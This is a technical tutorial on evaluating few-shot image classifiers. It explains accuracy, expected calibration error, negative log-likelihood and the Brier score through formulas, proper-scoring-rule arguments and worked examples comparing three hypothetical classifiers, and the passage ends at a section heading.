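# Measuring few-shot image classifiers with accuracy, expected calibration error and negative log-likelihood

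## Few-shot classifiers, their probabilities and the three scores

A few-shot image classifier learns to distinguish new classes of image using only a few labelled examples of each class, usually between 1 and 16. This is possible because most of its training uses a large collection of other images, and only the last step uses the new classes. The approach suits fields where labels are expensive. In medicine, labelling often takes a specialist's time, and a hospital may have only ten labelled scans of a rare condition, with no prospect of getting a thousand.

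The classifier assigns each image a probability for every class. Accuracy, usually the main score reported, is the share of test images whose most probable class is correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is an average penalty that grows as the probability of the true class shrinks. ECE and NLL matter when someone uses the probabilities to make decisions, for example by sending every scan with a confidence below 0.9 to a doctor.

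### The N-way K-shot task

Researchers usually test few-shot classifiers on small artificial problems. An N-way K-shot task, or episode, consists of a support set, with K labelled images from each of N classes, and some query images to classify. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) gave an early description of this setup.

Karania and Maul (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, ran a typical few-shot test on datasets that included photographs of 200 bird species. For each 5-way 5-shot task, they picked five species at random, then 20 different photographs of each. Five photographs per species formed the support set of 25, and the other 15 per species became the 75 queries. The classifier was given the labels of the support photographs and had to name the species in each query. Random guessing among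 the five species gets one in five right on average.

The simplest classifier in their comparison is a prototypical network, which needs little learning. A frozen pretrained network turns each photograph into a list of 384 numbers. The classifier averages the five lists for each species, measures the distance from a query's list to each average, and predicts the species with the nearest average.

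Accuracy on a single task is an unreliable measure of a classifier, because each of the 75 queries accounts for 1.3 percentage points and the five species might happen to be easy ones. Evaluators therefore compute accuracy on each task and average it over many tasks. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, give 600 tasks as the usual number, while Karania and Maul use 1,500 per dataset.

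A few-shot classifier may already have seen the "new classes" it is tested on. Vinyals and colleagues used the term for classes on which the model had never trained, and they built the miniImageNet benchmark for this from 100 classes in the large ImageNet collection. Their best 5-way 5-shot accuracy on it was 60.0%. Karania and Maul's prototypical network reaches 98.3% on held-out miniImageNet classes, but its underlying network had already trained on ImageNet, and they warn that it may well have seen those classes. On images of skin lesions, with one labelled image per class, the same classifier gets 28.4%, compared with 20% for guessing.

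### Fitting a pretrained model and scoring it on a full test set

In the other common setting, the evaluator fits a large pretrained model to K images of every class in a dataset at once, without episodes, and scores it on the dataset's whole test split. The model is usually CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and can already classify an image by comparing it with the class names. *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) uses this protocol with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 images per class, 11 datasets and three random seeds. For one mid-sized version of CLIP, average accuracy is 64.1% before fitting. The paper's best method raises it to 72.7% with one image per class and to 82.8% with sixteen.

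The term "full test set" is sometimes used loosely. The usual protocol has no separate test split for ImageNet, so researchers score on the official validation images. This is a problem if they also used those images to choose settings. *LE-GDA* (2026) avoids this by splitting each class's 50 validation images into 10 for choosing settings and 40 for scoring, which gives 40,000 scoring images in total.

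Few-shot methods also differ in what they fit. Some learn a few vectors that replace the words of the text prompt, some add small modules or low-rank corrections to the network's weights, and some update every weight. Even the choice of optimiser, the rule for turning errors into weight changes, can greatly affect the result. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) updated all of CLIP's weights with the optimiser Adam and got an average accuracy of 14.5% on six datasets. When they shrank Adam's steps to match those of plain gradient descent at the start, the average rose to 76.0%. A few-shot score therefore depends on the pretrained model, the fitting method and the settings together, so it isn't a property of CLIP alone.

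### What generalisation means here

In ordinary machine learning, a classifier generalises if it does well on images outside its training set. Few-shot work has to add the luck of the labelled images. Somebody labelled these five photographs of a sparrow and could as easily have labelled five others, and the fitted classifier would have been different. The quantity of interest is performance on unseen images of the new classes, averaged over the support sets that might have turned up:

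$$
\mathbb{E}_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,s(f_S(x),\,y)\,\big]
$$

Here $S$ is a randomly drawn support set, $f_S$ is the classifier fitted to it, $(x,y)$ is an unseen image with its true class, and $s$ is the score for one prediction. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that could have been drawn. (ECE exists only for a group of predictions, so for ECE the inner average becomes a single ECE over the unseen images.)

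The outer average matters because accuracy can depend heavily on which support set is drawn. In *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2026) drew 20 different support sets for the same COVID-19 classification task and kept the test images fixed. The accuracy of CoOp, a well-known prompt-learning method, ranged from 33.9% to 74.4% across the draws. This variation shrinks with more labels. Across their 11 biomedical datasets, the standard deviation of CoOp's accuracy between draws averages about 7 percentage points with one image per class and 2.5 with sixteen.

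Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, found even wider ranges by searching for the worst support images. They swapped images one at a time, choosing from 400 ordinary, correctly labelled candidates per class, and kept whichever swap lowered accuracy most. One method that averaged 71% with random single images per class fell to 5%, far below chance. Searching for the best images instead raised it to 88%. Agarwal and colleagues say that the really bad images are not common, so a random draw is unlikely to give 5%. Still, the accuracy from a single draw, reported without the spread across draws, could fall almost anywhere in a wide range.

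### From logits to confidence

A classifier first produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. In a prototypical network the logit can simply be minus the distance to the class average, so that nearer means higher. Logits can be any size and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$
p_{ic} = \frac{e^{z_{ic}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_{ij}}}
$$

where $z_{ic}$ is the logit of class $c$ for image $i$, $N$ is the number of classes, and $p_{ic}$ is the resulting probability. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1.

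If a classifier gives five classes the logits 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1, the softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.59, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.03. The predicted class is the first, because it has the largest probability, and the classifier's confidence is that probability, 0.59. Doubling all the logits leaves the predicted class the same but raises the confidence to about 0.85. Multiplying the logits by a positive number can therefore change the confidence a lot without changing the prediction. With five classes, confidence can't fall below 0.2, because the largest of five numbers that add up to 1 is at least a fifth.

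A classifier's confidence should match its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if this holds at every level of confidence. It is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident where its confidence is lower. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, calls overconfidence the worse of the two because it gives a false sense of security. The text also points out that one model can have both faults at different confidence levels. For example, a classifier might be right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 and 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.5.

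Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network of their day was markedly overconfident on a standard set of 100 image classes, while a five-layer network of an older design was well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) argues that this pattern has changed with foundation models, the large pretrained models that most few-shot work now starts from. An evaluator should therefore measure whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident instead of assuming that it is overconfident.

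### The three formulas

Guo and colleagues use $K$ for the number of classes, but most few-shot papers use it for the number of labelled images per class. Below, $n$ is the number of query or test images, $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted class, and the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ is the largest of the probabilities $p_{i1}, \dots, p_{iN}$.

Accuracy counts the correct predictions and divides by the number of images:

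$$
\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]
$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

ECE takes more steps, because nobody can check a single prediction for calibration. An image classified with confidence 0.8 turns out right or wrong, never 80% right. So the evaluator sorts the predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. With $M = 10$ bins of equal width, the choice in *EulerLoRA* (2026), a paper on calibrated fine-tuning, the last bin holds every prediction with a confidence above 0.9. Write $n_m$ for the number of predictions in bin number $m$. Each bin has an accuracy, $a_m$, and an average confidence, $c_m$:

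$$
a_m = \frac{\text{correct predictions in bin } m}{n_m}, \qquad
c_m = \frac{\text{total of the confidences in bin } m}{n_m}
$$

ECE is the average of the gaps between the two, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|a_m - c_m\big|
$$

The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so overconfident and underconfident bins both add to the total. The best value is zero. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

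NLL ignores the predicted class and looks up the probability of the true one:

$$
\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{i,y_i}
$$

where $p_{i,y_i}$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class of image $i$, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. If that probability is 1, the image adds nothing. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, at 0.01 it adds 4.6, and there is no upper limit as the probability approaches zero. This is why *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) describes NLL as especially hard on overconfident mistakes. In expectation NLL is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones, so calibration is part of what it measures.

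Papers use different conventions for NLL, which can confuse a reader comparing them. Guo and colleagues define it as a sum over the images, which grows with the size of the test set, while the formula above takes the average. Some papers drop the minus sign and report the log-likelihood, so that higher is better.

### A worked example: classifier A

Suppose classifier A faces 1,000 query images from 5-way tasks and gets 800 of them right. Its confidence is 0.99 on every image, right or wrong, and it splits the remaining 0.01 equally among the other four classes, 0.0025 each. (In logits, the winning class leads each of the others by about 6.)

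Its accuracy is 800/1,000 = 0.80.

All 1,000 of classifier A's predictions have the same confidence, so they fall in the same bin. That bin has an accuracy of 0.80 and an average confidence of 0.99, so the classifier is overconfident and its ECE is |0.80 − 0.99| = 0.19, or 19 percentage points.

For the NLL, each of the 800 correct predictions gave the true class a probability of 0.99 and adds −ln 0.99, about 0.010. Each of the 200 wrong ones gave the true class only 0.0025 and adds −ln 0.0025, about 5.99. The average is

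$$
\text{NLL} = \frac{800 \times 0.010 + 200 \times 5.99}{1000} \approx 1.21
$$

The 200 mistakes account for more than 99% of that total.

Uniform guessing provides a baseline for classifier A's NLL of 1.21. A classifier that gives each of five classes a probability of 0.2 has an NLL of −ln 0.2 = ln 5, about 1.61, on any images. By this measure, A is only moderately better than uniform guessing, even though it is right four times in five. A fairly small drop in accuracy would remove that advantage. If A had got 730 images right, with the same probabilities, its NLL would have been about 1.62, slightly worse than guessing.

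The NLL of a uniform guess rises with the number of classes. It is ln 20, or about 3.0, for 20-way tasks and about 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. NLLs from a 5-way task and a full ImageNet test are therefore not directly comparable.

### Where the scores entered few-shot work

All three scores were in use in few-shot classification by 2017. In *Discriminative k-shot learning using probabilistic models*, Bauer, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) reported log-likelihood and ECE as well as accuracy. They wrote that, to their knowledge, few-shot researchers had overlooked uncertainty even though it is high in this setting. They trained an ordinary network on 80 of the miniImageNet classes, then fitted a simple classifier to its features for classes from the remaining 20. They tested on 600 random 5-way tasks from those 20 classes, with 15 test images per class. With five labelled images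 per class, their main method reached 73.9% accuracy.

Bauer and colleagues also used logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, as a baseline. They varied its regularisation constant, which controls how strongly fitting holds the weights near zero, over several orders of magnitude. Accuracy did not change dramatically but calibration did, and no single value was best for both. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy results would have had little reason to prefer one constant to another. They also tried cross-validation, the textbook way to choose such a constant, which holds back some of the labelled images as a check. With five or ten labelled images per class, it gave accuracy comparable to their own method's but a much worse log-likelihood. With one image per class, there is nothing to hold back.

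That evidence comes from small images and 2017 networks, and the paper plots its few-shot ECE and log-likelihood results, which makes them hard to compare with later numbers. The practice of reporting these scores has since spread only unevenly. Kang and colleagues' 2026 study treats sampling variation carefully, but its main tables give accuracy and macro-F1, both of which depend only on the predicted classes.

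## What each score captures and what it misses

Accuracy, ECE and NLL each use a different part of the classifier's output. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. If classifier A predicted the same classes with a confidence of 0.21 on every image instead of 0.99, its accuracy would still be 0.80. Accuracy also counts a mistake the same whether the true class ranked a close second or last.

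ECE depends only on the classifier's confidence in its prediction for each image and whether that prediction was right. How the classifier divides the remaining probability has no effect. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where it could matter. Two classifiers both assign a probability of 0.9 to "no creature" for the same road image, but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other to "animal". The two outputs count the same for ECE, but a self-driving car might need to react to them differently.

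NLL depends only on the probability a classifier gives to the true class. If the road is empty, the two classifiers get the same NLL for that image, about 0.11. If a person is there, the first classifier's NLL is 2.30 and the second's is infinite, because it gave that class zero probability. The split of the remaining probability therefore affects NLL only on images whose true class is one of the less likely ones.

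A wrong prediction can have a better (lower) NLL than a right one. If a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.45 and another class 0.50, the prediction is wrong and its NLL is 0.80. If it gives the true class 0.30 and four others 0.175 each, the prediction is right but its NLL is 1.20. NLL also has no upper limit, so one image can change the average a lot. In a task with 75 queries, a single image whose true class got a probability of one in a million adds 0.18 to the task's NLL.

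### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to predicted probabilities once the true class is known. When lower scores are better, the rule is proper if predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest possible expected score. It is strictly proper if every other prediction gives a higher expected score.

Suppose a blurred photograph shows either a sparrow or a finch, and 70% of photographs that look just like it show sparrows. The true probability of "sparrow", given only the image, is then 0.7. Predicting 0.7 gives an expected NLL of 0.61, while predicting 0.9 gives 0.76 and predicting 0.5 gives 0.69.

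The general proof is short. Let $\pi_c$ be the true probability of class $c$ and $p_c$ the stated one. The expected NLL of the statement is $-\sum_c \pi_c \ln p_c$. Subtracting the expected NLL of the true probabilities leaves

$$
\sum_c \pi_c \ln\frac{\pi_c}{p_c} \;=\; -\sum_c \pi_c \ln\frac{p_c}{\pi_c} \;\ge\; -\sum_c \pi_c\left(\frac{p_c}{\pi_c}-1\right) \;=\; 1-\sum_c p_c \;\ge\; 0
$$

where the sums run over the classes with $\pi_c > 0$. The first inequality uses the fact that $\ln t$ is never more than $t-1$, and equals it only at $t=1$. So the difference is zero only when every $p_c$ equals $\pi_c$, which makes NLL strictly proper.

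The expression on the left is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the stated probabilities to the true ones. It measures the extra expected NLL from stating $p$ when the truth is $\pi$. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping $p$ and $\pi$ can change its value.

Accuracy is also proper when counted as errors, so that lower is better, but Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that it is not strictly proper. For the blurred photograph, a classifier that gives "sparrow" any probability above 0.5 predicts "sparrow" and has an expected accuracy of 0.7. Stating the true probability, 0.7, therefore gives the best possible expected accuracy, but stating 0.99 gives the same result.

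Ferrer and Ramos also connect proper scoring rules to decisions. Suppose someone sets a penalty for each kind of mistake, such as missing a tumour or wasting a doctor's hour, and then always takes the action with the lowest expected penalty under the stated probabilities. The resulting penalty is a proper scoring rule. Error rate is the special case where every mistake has the same penalty. With two classes, NLL adds up such penalties over all possible trade-offs between the two kinds of mistake, which makes it a reasonable default when nobody knows yet how people will use the probabilities.

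### Why ECE is not a proper scoring rule

A classifier that ignores the image can still get an ECE of zero, the best possible value, by always predicting the class frequencies. In a balanced 5-way task, it gives every class a probability of 0.2. All five classes tie, and whichever one the software picks is correct for exactly a fifth of the queries, so confidence and accuracy are both 0.2.

On a balanced five-class test set, a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 1/5 has an ECE of zero. With unlimited test images, a perfect classifier that outputs the true probabilities would also have an ECE of zero, so ECE can't distinguish it from one that has learned nothing. On a finite test set, the perfect classifier's ECE will usually be slightly higher, because the accuracy in each bin differs from the confidence by chance. NLL does distinguish the two, because the constant classifier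 gets ln 5, or 1.61, and the perfect classifier gets a lower value whenever the images carry any information about the class.

Every proper scoring rule has its own measure of calibration error, as the next part shows for NLL. Ferrer and Ramos show that the absolute gap used in ECE does not correspond to any proper scoring rule. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, find that among ECE variants that raise the gap to some power, only the squared gap corresponds to one, the Brier score, described below.

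### Splitting NLL into calibration and refinement

NLL mixes two kinds of failure, and a little algebra separates them. Take all the images to which the classifier gives one particular set of probabilities $p$. Let $r_c$ be the share of those images whose true class is $c$. The average NLL in this group is

$$
-\sum_c r_c \ln p_c \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_c r_c \ln\frac{r_c}{p_c}}_{\text{calibration}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_c r_c \ln r_c\Big)}_{\text{refinement}}
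$$

This holds because $\ln(r_c/p_c) = \ln r_c - \ln p_c$, so the terms in $\ln r_c$ cancel. Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, gives the split for the whole test.

For a group of images that receive the same predicted probabilities, the calibration part of the negative log-likelihood is the KL divergence between the group's actual class frequencies and those probabilities. It is zero only if the two match. The refinement part is the entropy of the true classes within the group, which measures how mixed they are. It is zero if all the images belong to the same class and largest if every class is equally common.

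*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two parts in a more practical way. Refinement is the lowest NLL the classifier could reach if each set of stated probabilities were replaced with another, always using the same replacement for the same set. Calibration is the amount of NLL that the best such replacement would remove. In real data, almost every image gets its own set of probabilities, so an evaluator can't measure the calibration part by grouping images with identical outputs. The evaluator can instead estimate it by recalibrating the classifier and seeing how far NLL falls. Real recalibration methods can only make simple replacements, so this estimate may be too low.

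Berta and colleagues estimated both parts of the NLL while training a network on small photographs. The two estimates reached their lowest values at different times, and neither was at its lowest when the NLL was.

Refinement has two sources, which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) separate with a small example in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*. Two kinds of input are equally common, and the answer is "yes" for 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. A classifier that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and its NLL is 0.69. Of this, 0.37 is information lost by treating both kinds alike. The other 0.33 would remain even for a perfect classifier, since the inputs don't fully determine the answer. Recalibration can't reduce either part. Reducing the first requires a better classifier, and reducing the second requires more informative inputs, such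 as sharper photographs. On real images, nobody knows the true probabilities, so it is hard to say how much of the refinement part a better classifier could remove.

### The split for classifier A

Classifier A has a confidence of 0.99, is right 80% of the time and has an NLL of 1.21. To split that number, we also need to know where its errors fall. Assume that they fall equally on the other four classes: whichever class A predicts, that class is the true one for 80% of the images, and each of the others is the true one for 5%. A states 0.99 for the predicted class and 0.0025 for each of the rest. Then

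$$
\text{calibration} = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.99} + 4\times 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.0025} \approx -0.17+0.60 = 0.43
$$

$$
\text{refinement} = -0.8\ln 0.8 - 4\times 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.18+0.60 = 0.78
$$

The two contributions add up to an NLL of 1.21. If A assigned a probability of 0.80 to its predicted class and 0.05 to each of the other four, its NLL would fall to 0.78 and its ECE to zero, without any change in its predicted classes.

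To get an NLL below 0.78, A would have to distinguish images better, but it wouldn't necessarily have to classify more of them correctly. Suppose it could separate the images into 500 easy ones and 500 hard ones, and classified 475 of the easy ones and 325 of the hard ones correctly. Its accuracy would still be 0.80. If it assigned its predicted class a probability of 0.95 on easy images and 0.65 on hard ones, and split the remainder equally among the other classes, ECE would again be zero, but NLL would be 0.70. Accuracy and ECE don't reflect this improvement, though it would help anyone who wanted to send the hard images to an expert.

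### Calibration of the top class and of the whole output

The calibration part of NLL covers all the probabilities a model gives for each image, while ECE covers only the largest one. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to ECE, calls the version that ECE measures "confidence calibration" and lists two others. Class-wise calibration requires that 30% of the images given a probability of 0.3 for "finch" show finches, and likewise for every class and every probability. Multi-class calibration, or full calibration, requires that among images given 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes, those classes occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and likewise for every other set of probabilities.

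Class-wise and full calibration are equivalent for two classes but can differ for three, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues show with a made-up classifier that has six equally common outputs.

| Stated probabilities | True frequencies | Predicted class is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.0, 0.7, 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 50% |
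| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.0, 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 50% |

The confidence is 0.6 in every row and the last column averages to 60%, so ECE is zero. The classifier is also calibrated for each class separately. For example, it gives the first class a probability of 0.1 in the top two rows, where the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0, which average to 0.1. But no row's full set of probabilities matches the true frequencies, so the calibration part of the classifier's NLL is about 0.06.

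A user would want full calibration, but it is very hard to measure directly. An evaluator would need many images with nearly the same set of predicted probabilities, and the number of possible sets grows rapidly as classes are added. A 5-way task with 75 queries has far too few images for this. Pooling class-wise calibration results across few-shot tasks means little, because class 3 may be a sparrow in one task and a gull in the next.

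Confidence calibration is therefore a compromise. Chidambaram and Ge show that the error for the top class is never larger than the error for the whole output if both are measured with KL divergence or both with squared distance. A large confidence error therefore means that the whole output is badly calibrated, but the whole output can also be badly calibrated when the confidence error is small. For classifier A, both errors are 0.43 because A divides the remaining probability among the other classes in the same proportions as its mistakes.

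### Should calibration error judge a classifier?

Ferrer and Ramos argue that classifiers should be judged only by a proper scoring rule, and that calibration error is useful only to a developer deciding whether to add a recalibration step. They object partly to reporting accuracy and ECE side by side. If one classifier has better accuracy and the other has better ECE, readers can't tell from the two numbers which to use, whereas a proper score gives a single answer.

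A classifier with a lower ECE can still give worse probabilities, as measured by NLL. In one comparison, two networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The smaller network, after recalibration, had an ECE of 0.8 percentage points. The larger one, without recalibration, had an ECE of 3.2 points, but its NLL was about 9% lower. Recalibrating the larger network would have cut its NLL by a fifth.

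Ferrer and Ramos propose replacing ECE with "calibration loss", the fall in NLL (or another proper score) after recalibration fitted on data other than the test images. Expressed as a percentage, it shows how much of the classifier's NLL a developer could remove by recalibrating, which ECE doesn't show. Recalibration removed 32% of the NLL for one CIFAR-10 network with an ECE of 5.0 points, but 0.8% for a CIFAR-100 network with an ECE of 5.6 points.

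The second of those networks also shows a weakness in the proposal. Its ECE was still 5.0 points after recalibration, so the low calibration loss may mean that the recalibration method was too simple for this network, a possibility that Ferrer and Ramos raise. A developer who looked only at calibration loss might have concluded that the confidences were fine.

Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, follow the advice in a setting close to few-shot learning, but with text instead of images. They adapt language models with small amounts of labelled data, judge them by error rate and NLL, and report ECE only in an appendix. They cite earlier results on trivia questions where the original model had the best Brier score but the methods meant to calibrate it gave the best ECE. Those methods had made the model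 worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and they think one should keep the original model.

This argument seems right for choosing between classifiers, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave ECE out of a report. Ferrer and Ramos hold that reporting a system's calibration has no practical role if nobody can change the system. But a doctor who sees "0.99" on a screen wants to know whether to believe it. For an overconfident classifier, an ECE of 0.19 means that its confidence is on average 19 percentage points too high, which no one could work out from an NLL of 1.21. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so it helps to report average confidence minus accuracy next to it.

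Other work also supports measuring calibration separately. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, a 2025 paper on yes-or-no decisions, derives the extra decision loss due to miscalibration and bounds the extra loss that remains once a classifier is calibrated. Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a calibration error and a proper score together. They show that when only ECE and accuracy are reported, a trivial method that gives every image the same confidence can easily come out ahead. They would also like the calibration error to match the proper score, with KL divergence for NLL and squared distance for the Brier score. Matching them is tidier mathematically, but a doctor would find a KL divergence of 0.43 no easier to use than an NLL.

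### The Brier score

The Brier score is the other widely used strictly proper scoring rule. For each image, one takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome for every class, where the outcome is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, then squares the differences and adds them up:

$$
\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\big(p_{ic}-\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]\big)^2
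$$

The Brier score for each image runs from 0 to 2, so a single image can have only a limited effect on the average. Some papers, such as Ferrer and Ramos's, divide the score by the number of classes and so report much smaller numbers for the same predictions. Unlike NLL, the Brier score depends on how the classifier divides the probability among the wrong classes. If the true class gets 0.9, the score for that image is 0.020 when one other class has the remaining 0.1, and 0.015 when two share it equally.

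Classifier A has a Brier score of 0.395, compared with 0.80 for a uniform guess. Like NLL, the Brier score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, but with squared distance in place of KL divergence. For A these parts are 0.045 and 0.35, so miscalibration accounts for about 11% of its Brier score but 36% of its NLL. A's Brier score is about halfway between a uniform guess and a perfect score, while its NLL is only a quarter of the way.

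The Brier score and NLL can validly rank two classifiers differently because they penalise very small probabilities differently. Lowering the probability of an image's true class from 0.01 to 0.0001 hardly changes the Brier score but adds 4.6 to that image's NLL. Ferrer and Ramos simulated an overconfident system that had the same NLL as a calibrated one tested on harder data, but a better Brier score. They prefer NLL for high-stakes uses, where someone may act on a very small probability. The Brier score is a sensible choice if extreme probabilities don't matter much in the application, or if a handful of images dominates the NLL. An evaluator can report both, but should decide beforehand which one to use for choosing the best classifier.

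### Computing NLL in practice

**The logarithm.** Most machine-learning software computes NLL with the natural logarithm, as the formulas here do. A paper that uses base 2 reports values about 1.44 times as large, so classifier A's NLL of 1.21 becomes 1.74. The ranking of classifiers stays the same, but values in different bases aren't directly comparable.

**Zero probabilities.** If the true class of even one image has a probability of exactly zero, the NLL of the whole test is infinite. A softmax never gives zero in theory. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, though, a class whose logit trails the winner's by more than about 104 gets a probability that rounds to zero. One avoids this by computing the NLL of an image directly from the logits:

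$$
-\ln p_{i,y_i} = \ln\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_{ij}} - z_{i,y_i}
$$

Software that computes NLL from logits should first subtract the largest logit from all of them so that the exponentials don't overflow. Standard library functions for cross-entropy, another name for NLL, do this automatically when given logits instead of probabilities.

Some recalibration methods assign some classes a probability of exactly zero. If the correct class is one of them, the NLL is infinite, however it is computed. Chidambaram and Ge tested a pretrained image model on 40,000 ImageNet images and got an NLL of 0.65. The NLL became infinite after histogram binning or isotonic regression, which replace the model's probabilities with frequencies counted on other data, although accuracy fell by only 3.1 and 1.3 percentage points respectively.

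A common remedy is clipping, which raises every probability below a small floor to that floor and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The choice of floor can determine the result. If 50 of 1,000 images have a zero for the true class, they add about 0.81 to the average NLL with a floor of $10^{-7}$ and about 1.73 with a floor of $10^{-15}$. Anyone who clips should use the same floor for every classifier and report both the floor and the number of images affected.

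**Ensembles and posterior samples.** Some few-shot methods make several predictions for each image, either from separately fitted classifiers or from one Bayesian model with weights drawn at random many times. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the combined prediction is the negative logarithm of the average probability given to the true class. If two classifiers give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the NLL is 0.69. Averaging their separate NLLs gives 1.20, which measures how well the classifiers do individually. This average is never lower than the NLL of the combined prediction, so reporting it as the ensemble's score can make the ensemble look worse than it is. Averaging the logits gives a different combined prediction, so a report should state whether it averaged probabilities, NLLs or logits.

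The evaluator should compute accuracy and ECE from the ensemble's averaged probabilities too. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn that averaging perfectly calibrated classifiers generally doesn't give a calibrated result, so an ensemble can be poorly calibrated even when each member has a good ECE.

**Different numbers of classes.** A uniform guess has a higher NLL when there are more classes, so raw values from 5-way and 20-way tasks can't be compared directly. Ferrer and Ramos suggest dividing by the NLL of a classifier that always outputs the class frequencies, which is ln N for N equally common classes. Classifier A then gets 0.75, and the same NLL on a 20-way task would give 0.40. A value above 1 means the probabilities are worse than using the class frequencies alone, though recalibration can fix this. One speaker-recognition system in their tests scored 1.97 before recalibration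 and 0.008 after.

Dividing this way puts the guessing baseline at 1 for every task, but it doesn't make the tasks equally hard, since five similar sparrows may be harder to tell apart than twenty unrelated objects. Comparisons between classifiers are safest when they use the same tasks and images.

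## How the three scores come to disagree

Suppose that two more classifiers, B and C, are tested on the same 1,000 query images as classifier A, again in 5-way tasks. B gets 700 right, with a confidence of 0.70 on every image. C also gets 700 right, but it has a confidence of 0.95 on 600 images, all of which it gets right, and 0.40 on the other 400, of which it gets 100 right. Like A, both split the remaining probability equally among the other four classes.

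| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.19 | 1.21 | 0.395 |
| B | 0.70 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.488 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.332 |

A is best on accuracy, B on ECE and C on NLL.

A has the highest accuracy because it gets 100 more images right, and its 0.99 confidence on its 200 mistakes doesn't lower that score. B has the lowest ECE because all its predictions fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70. C's predictions fall in two bins. It is underconfident by 0.05 on the 600 easy images and overconfident by 0.15 on the 400 hard ones, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

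For the NLL, B gives the true class 0.70 when it is right and 0.075 when it is wrong. C gives it 0.95 on the easy images, and 0.40 or 0.15 on the hard ones:

$$
\text{NLL}_B = -0.7\ln 0.70 - 0.3\ln 0.075 \approx 0.25 + 0.78 = 1.03
$$

$$
\text{NLL}_C = -0.6\ln 0.95 - 0.1\ln 0.40 - 0.3\ln 0.15 \approx 0.03 + 0.09 + 0.57 = 0.69
$$

C wins because it puts most of its confidence where it is right and hedges elsewhere.

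The best choice depends on the use. If the software must name a class for every image and nobody looks at the probabilities, A is best. But a hospital might send every image with a confidence below 0.9 to a doctor. With A, the doctor would see no images and 200 errors would get through. With B, the doctor would see all 1,000 images. With C, the doctor would see 400 images, and the 600 that got through would all be correct. Changing the threshold wouldn't help with A or B, because each has the same confidence on every image.

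Perfect recalibration would leave C with the lowest NLL but move B, which has a perfect ECE, from second to last. If each classifier's mistakes are spread equally over the other four classes, C's NLL would fall to 0.64 and B's would stay at 1.03, compared with the 0.78 already worked out for A. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, is enough to recalibrate A. It would lower C's NLL only from 0.692 to 0.687, because C needs to be more confident on the easy images and less confident on the hard ones.

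### One confidence for every ImageNet image

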